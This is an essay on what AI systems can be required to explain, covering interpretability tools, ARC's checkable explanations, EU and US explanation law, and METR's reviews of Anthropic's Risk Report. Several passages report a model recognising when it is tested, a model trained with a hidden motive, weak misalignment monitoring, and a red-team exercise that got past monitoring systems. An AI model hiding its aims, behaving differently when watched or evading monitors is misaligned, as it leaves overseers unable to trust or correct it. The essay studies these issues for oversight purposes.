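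So the researchers use the texts mainly as a source of hypotheses, which they test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They searched and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, so the texts were useful without anyone having to trust them.

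For some claims no such record exists. The texts indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations, but nobody can observe this recognition directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made some tests more realistic, which should make a model less suspicious, and found that signs of suspicion became rarer. This result supports the measure as a whole but can't confirm the tool's output for any one conversation.

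In a comparison of methods, AI investigators had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They usually failed, but they succeeded more often with the tool (12–15% of the time) than without it (less than 3%).

Lindsey takes a similar view in a December 2026 update. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough that Anthropic uses them in monitoring its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a comparable change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful about complete explanations than either team, but his evidence is too recent to show whether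 they gave up too soon.

### Explanations for an algorithm to check

All these methods produce a description that a person can read. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, has proposed dropping that requirement. It looks for explanations that an algorithm can check, even if no person could follow them.

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the mathematical idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). An algorithm would take a precisely defined quantity, such as how often a network produces a dangerous output, together with arguments about it, and return an estimate. It would treat things as unrelated until it was given an argument that they were connected.

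Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals are on together, and each is on for one input in 100. With no further argument, the estimate is 1/100 × 1/100, or one input in 10,000. Given an argument that a phrase that occurs in one input in 200 turns on both signals, the estimate rises to about one in 200. This is Nanda's problem of the pointed objects and the socks. An algorithm might track millions of such connections, while a person could track a few.

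The proposal resembles checking the Riemann proof, except that an argument that leaves out a connection still yields an estimate, which may be badly wrong, whereas a proof with a missing step fails. There are also agreed rules for proofs but not for revising estimates like these, and the 2022 paper presents a general algorithm as a goal that had not yet been reached.

People would still have to define "dangerous output" precisely enough for an algorithm to use, as Mathlib's contributors did for the Riemann hypothesis. For most of the harms people worry about, nobody has written such a definition.

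## What AI systems can be required to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful", and judges had to interpret it in a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

Under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An Austrian phone company turned away a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which produced the assessment, how it had reached its result. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and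 sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy. A person can see that this doesn't explain a refusal without understanding credit scoring.

An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. She could then have checked what the firm told her. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, however complex its system was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

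The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, since this would show what the decision depended on. For example, the firm could have told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could have understood this and replied that she had in fact lived there for four years, or argued that having lived there for only one year is a poor reason to refuse a €10 contract.

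But she couldn't check that the system would have accepted her after three years, because she can't run it. The firm also chooses which change to mention. If a different postcode would have changed the result too, the firm might prefer not to say so.

The firm claimed that the details were a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that in such cases the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria's rule that companies could generally refuse such requests to protect trade secrets was therefore invalid. So the law requires a faithful explanation that the customer can follow and use to contest the decision, but it doesn't require that she be able to check for herself that it is faithful.

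### Duties under the EU AI Act and American credit law

The GDPR's right covers decisions made by automated means alone. The EU AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions that people make with help from an AI system, if the system is "high-risk". High-risk uses include hiring, school admissions and credit scoring.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, to interpret its output. The developer must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the employee who oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by the bank's decision can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and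 the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The date for Article 86 did not change, but the article probably has little practical effect yet because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators also postponed the rules that define those.

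American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, the reasons must be specific and the ones the lender actually used. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's residence was too long or too short. It also requires a lender to give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible agency, advised lenders that using a model too complicated to explain did not excuse them from giving specific reasons.

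| Rule | Who receives the information | Must they be able to follow it? | Must they be able to evaluate it? | Can they contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | The person affected | Yes | No, but a regulator or court can | Yes |
| AI Act, article 13 | The organisation using the system | Yes, well enough to interpret the output | Partly, using information about accuracy | Not applicable |
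| AI Act, article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Yes | Yes, in effect, because they must know when to override the output | They can override it |
| AI Act, article 86 | The person affected | Yes | No | Only under other laws |
| US credit rules | The applicant | Only in part | No | They can dispute errors in their credit report or sue for discrimination |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring an ability to evaluate, and it applies to an employee who will often be checking a system that is usually right. Experiments on AI advice suggest that even experts find such a system hard to check. A company can comply by training its staff and giving them the authority to overrule the system, but they may still miss the cases in which they should.

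### The argument for a stronger requirement

None of these rules requires that the person affected can evaluate the explanation. Someone who thinks they should could argue as follows:

1. Whoever makes a decision that seriously affects people owes them reasons for it.
2. Reasons are worth little to people who can't evaluate them.
3. Some AI systems can't give reasons that the people affected can evaluate.
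4. A system that can't give people what it owes them should not make the decision.

It follows that those systems should not make decisions that seriously affect people.

The premise about the worth of reasons is too strong. CK could use the firm's explanation to find a mistake in her records, or take it to a lawyer, without being able to tell whether it described the system correctly. Even the flaws in an explanation can be useful. The mismatch between CK's excellent score and the refusal helped her show a court that the firm had not told her enough.

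A weaker version of that premise still holds. If nobody can evaluate a company's reasons, the company can give whichever reasons sound best with little risk. This supports requiring that somebody be able to evaluate them, and the Court of Justice roughly ensured this by giving regulators and courts access to the details.

### Whether people meet the same standard

The last premise would also rule out many human decision-makers. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand detailed explanations from algorithms are applying a double standard. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept reasons based on what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, without asking what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at about that level should be enough from an AI system too.

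Juries in England and the United States decide whether people go to prison and usually give no reasons. The reasons people do give are not always the real ones. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other one. Most people didn't notice. They explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have.

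Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a stricter standard in some situations, including automated transport. When a human driver misses a stop sign, other people can guess the likely causes, such as tiredness or a phone, and know roughly what to do about them. An image-recognition system may misread the same sign because of a few stickers that wouldn't confuse a person. "It thought the sign was a speed limit" is an explanation at the level that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't help anyone predict which sign the system will misread next.

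There are two other reasons for a stricter standard. A lender can use the same faulty model in every branch, so its errors can affect more customers than a prejudiced loan officer in one branch. A model is also easier to question. A lender can rerun it in seconds with a different postcode for the applicant, but nobody can return a loan officer to an earlier state of mind to run the same test. The lender therefore has less excuse for not answering what-if questions about a model.

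These replies justify asking more of AI systems in some respects, but they don't establish the premise. An AI system should be compared with the actual alternative. If an AI system and a loan officer both fall short, banning only the AI leaves applicants with the loan officer, who may be less accurate and no better at explaining.

### Tested reliability instead of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and are right to do so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors had good evidence that the drugs worked, and a plausible mechanism would have been a poor substitute for that evidence.

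Following an explanation can be a poor substitute for testing it. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to many people who had survived heart attacks. The explanation was easy to follow. Irregular beats often come before a sudden death, so drugs that suppress them should prevent deaths. Then a trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. Patients and doctors who could follow the explanation could not have found the error in it by thinking harder.

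Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied a similar argument to medical AI in 2021. They think doctors can justifiably trust a system that nobody understands, given enough evidence that it is reliable. That evidence can come from checks on the software, tests of whether small changes upset the results, expert knowledge and a history of success. They add that trusting a result doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on it, which is partly an ethical question.

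Reliability has to be measured in the conditions where people will use the system, and test scores can fail to reveal problems with that measurement. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers caught the problem because the model consisted of rules that a person could read. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but they decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody had spotted.

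Some decisions also leave no record from which to measure reliability. A lender learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. And tested reliability can justify using a system without justifying every decision it makes, so an overall success rate is little use to someone who says the system is wrong about them. A system that is right 95% of the time gets 5,000 of every 100,000 applications wrong, and each of those 5,000 applicants needs some way to show that their decision was one of the errors.

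### What happens to experts who must explain themselves

Requiring explanations that outsiders can evaluate may also make decisions worse. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that demands for public accountability were distorting the work of professionals such as doctors and teachers, because they had to meet targets chosen for being easy to measure. She also thought that people may write less honestly when they know that everything they write will become public.

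C. Thi Nguyen developed the argument in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Experts often act for reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they can invent reasons that outsiders will accept, which is O'Neill's worry about dishonesty. Or they can be honest and take only actions that outsiders would approve of. Nguyen thinks this is also a loss, because the experts stop using part of what they know. For example, donors can easily see what share of a charity's money goes on administration. A charity that expects donors to judge it by that figure has a reason to cut staff training, even if its managers know that training makes its aid more effective.

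Developers who train a model on people's approval of its explanations reward it for sounding right. A lender that must give reasons applicants will accept may drop a factor that predicts repayment well but looks odd. Dropping it could make the lender's decisions less accurate, but that isn't always bad. If people with a certain brand of phone repay more often, an applicant can reasonably object to losing a loan over their phone, however accurate the prediction.

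Nguyen describes a trade-off in which making experts answer to people who lack their training causes harm, but secrecy protects bias and corruption as well as expertise. He therefore doesn't conclude that experts should be left alone. The harm should be smaller when the evaluator is another expert. O'Neill likewise favored accountability to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence.

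### Informed consent

Patients have long had to decide whether to have an operation even though they can rarely judge the surgeon's account of why it should work. The law requires doctors to explain something narrower. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not told her that her baby's shoulders had a 9–10% chance of getting stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. The Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and about the alternatives.

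The mother didn't need to understand obstetrics to use that information. She needed to know what would probably happen if she chose a natural birth or a caesarean. These are what-if answers about outcomes she cared about, and only she could say how much each mattered to her. She would still have had to trust the doctor's figure.

Wilkinson and Levy (2024) argue in *Scaffolding informed consent* that the usual approach to informed consent still treats patients as too independent. It gives them unbiased information and then protects them from influence while they decide. But people rely on others for much of what they know, and Wilkinson and Levy extend this point to values. Someone can be committed to equality or self-determination without having worked out what it requires in a difficult case, and people usually work this out with others they trust. If doctors separate a patient from those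 people, her decision may express her values less well.

Wilkinson and Levy propose that doctors ask patients how they have made big decisions before and whom they talked to, and spread the discussion over several meetings so that patients can consult those people. For some patients, a video call from home may be better than a meeting in a clinic, because familiar people and sources are close by. A patient can also ask the doctor to recommend an option or to make the decision. Wilkinson and Levy compare the doctor to a walking guide, who may carry most of the load for one person and just point out a route on the map for another.

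They hold that other people partly constitute a patient's decision rather than merely influence it, which is a stronger claim than these proposals need. A sceptic can reject it and still think it sensible to ask a frightened patient whom she would like to call. They acknowledge the harder problem that the same parent or friend may help one patient think and put pressure on another. They say that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell which is happening, and that research is urgently needed on how doctors could tell.

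This kind of support helps most with the part of a decision that depends on the patient's values. A patient's sister may know what the patient fears, but probably can't tell whether the surgeon's figures are right. Informed consent works fairly well because drug regulators, hospital committees and trial researchers have already checked the medicine. CK had nobody to do such checks until she complained to the data protection authority.

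### Evaluation by delegates

When the people affected can't evaluate an explanation, they can delegate the task to someone such as a regulator, an auditor or an expert adviser. They then have to evaluate the delegate, using the kinds of evidence about experts that Goldman describes. How much the delegate can see and publish also matters.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long argument that its AI models posed little risk of catastrophe. One part concerns misalignment, where a model has aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. Claude also reviews the assessment in one section of the report.

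Few people could evaluate Anthropic's Risk Report, and the public version was incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on that document. So they could check whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described its own systems and tests correctly.

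Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Someone can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, as with Newton's correct answer about the dice. The reason for the conclusion still matters here because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, it may stop being low when Anthropic builds more capable ones. Good methods for finding misalignment would have provided longer-lasting reassurance.

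Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who evaluated the published argument perfectly would still have come away with too good an impression of the monitoring, because they couldn't see those examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But such a right affects how much a favourable review should count. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer gives a favourable verdict 90% of the time when a system is safe and 30% of the time when it isn't. Someone who gave the system a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to 75% after one favourable review. But suppose the company could have hired five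 such reviewers, working independently, and published only a favourable verdict. At least one of the five would be favourable almost every time if the system is safe, and 83% of the time if it isn't. The same person should then raise their estimate only to about 55%. The review that METR published was critical, which is some evidence that the veto did not work this way.

METR published another review two weeks later, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. It again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public document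 "overall understates" how much AI development at the company was accelerating.

METR had far more access this time, but the public could check less of what it found. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its findings about the acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

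That is a real reason for secrecy, but the company that benefits shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is justified. A delegate can help with this too. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), reviewers read an unredacted document and assessed whether Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified. A regulator with legal powers could go further and overrule the company, as an EU court can when a firm claims its scoring method is a trade secret.

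Delegates can also test a system instead of reading about it. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Getting past a monitor shows that it can fail, regardless of what its developers wrote about it.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

Much of the disagreement about what AI systems should explain comes from people wanting explanations for different purposes. An explanation that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another, and who is best placed to evaluate it also depends on the purpose.

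| Purpose | Explanation needed | Who should evaluate it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Which facts about the person counted, and what would have changed the result | The person and an adviser, with a regulator or court for anything secret | Check the facts, ask whether the reasons are lawful, and rerun the system with the facts changed |
| Correcting an error | What in the system or its training data produced the error | Engineers, with experts in the subject | Change the supposed cause and see whether the error disappears in new cases too |
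| Approving a system | Why it should work where people will use it, and how it could fail | Independent specialists with access to the system | Try it on new cases and try to make it fail |
| Assigning blame | What happened, who could have prevented it and what they knew | Investigators, then a court | Compare the account with records made at the time |

A regulator can't investigate every €10 phone contract, but it could pick 100 of a company's explanations at random and rerun the system to see whether the stated changes would have altered the results. If one explanation in 20 were false, the regulator would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks work better for credit refusals than for long arguments, because the company gives many separate explanations and each one is quick to check. The checks would give customers some reason to believe even the explanations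 that nobody checked.

In experiments, verifiable explanations help people catch wrong answers. They are mostly useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, and less useful to an engineer who already knows the answer is wrong. The engineer needs a faithful account of what produced the answer, and has to test that account by changing the system.

Assigning blame depends least on what an AI system says about itself. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, people will ask it why, and it will probably give a fluent answer that may not be true. Investigators need to know what instructions the agent had, what it did and in what order, who gave it permission to delete files, and whether anyone had been warned that it might delete them. They can find this out only if the company kept records before anything went wrong, so a duty to keep those records may help them more than a duty to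 explain.
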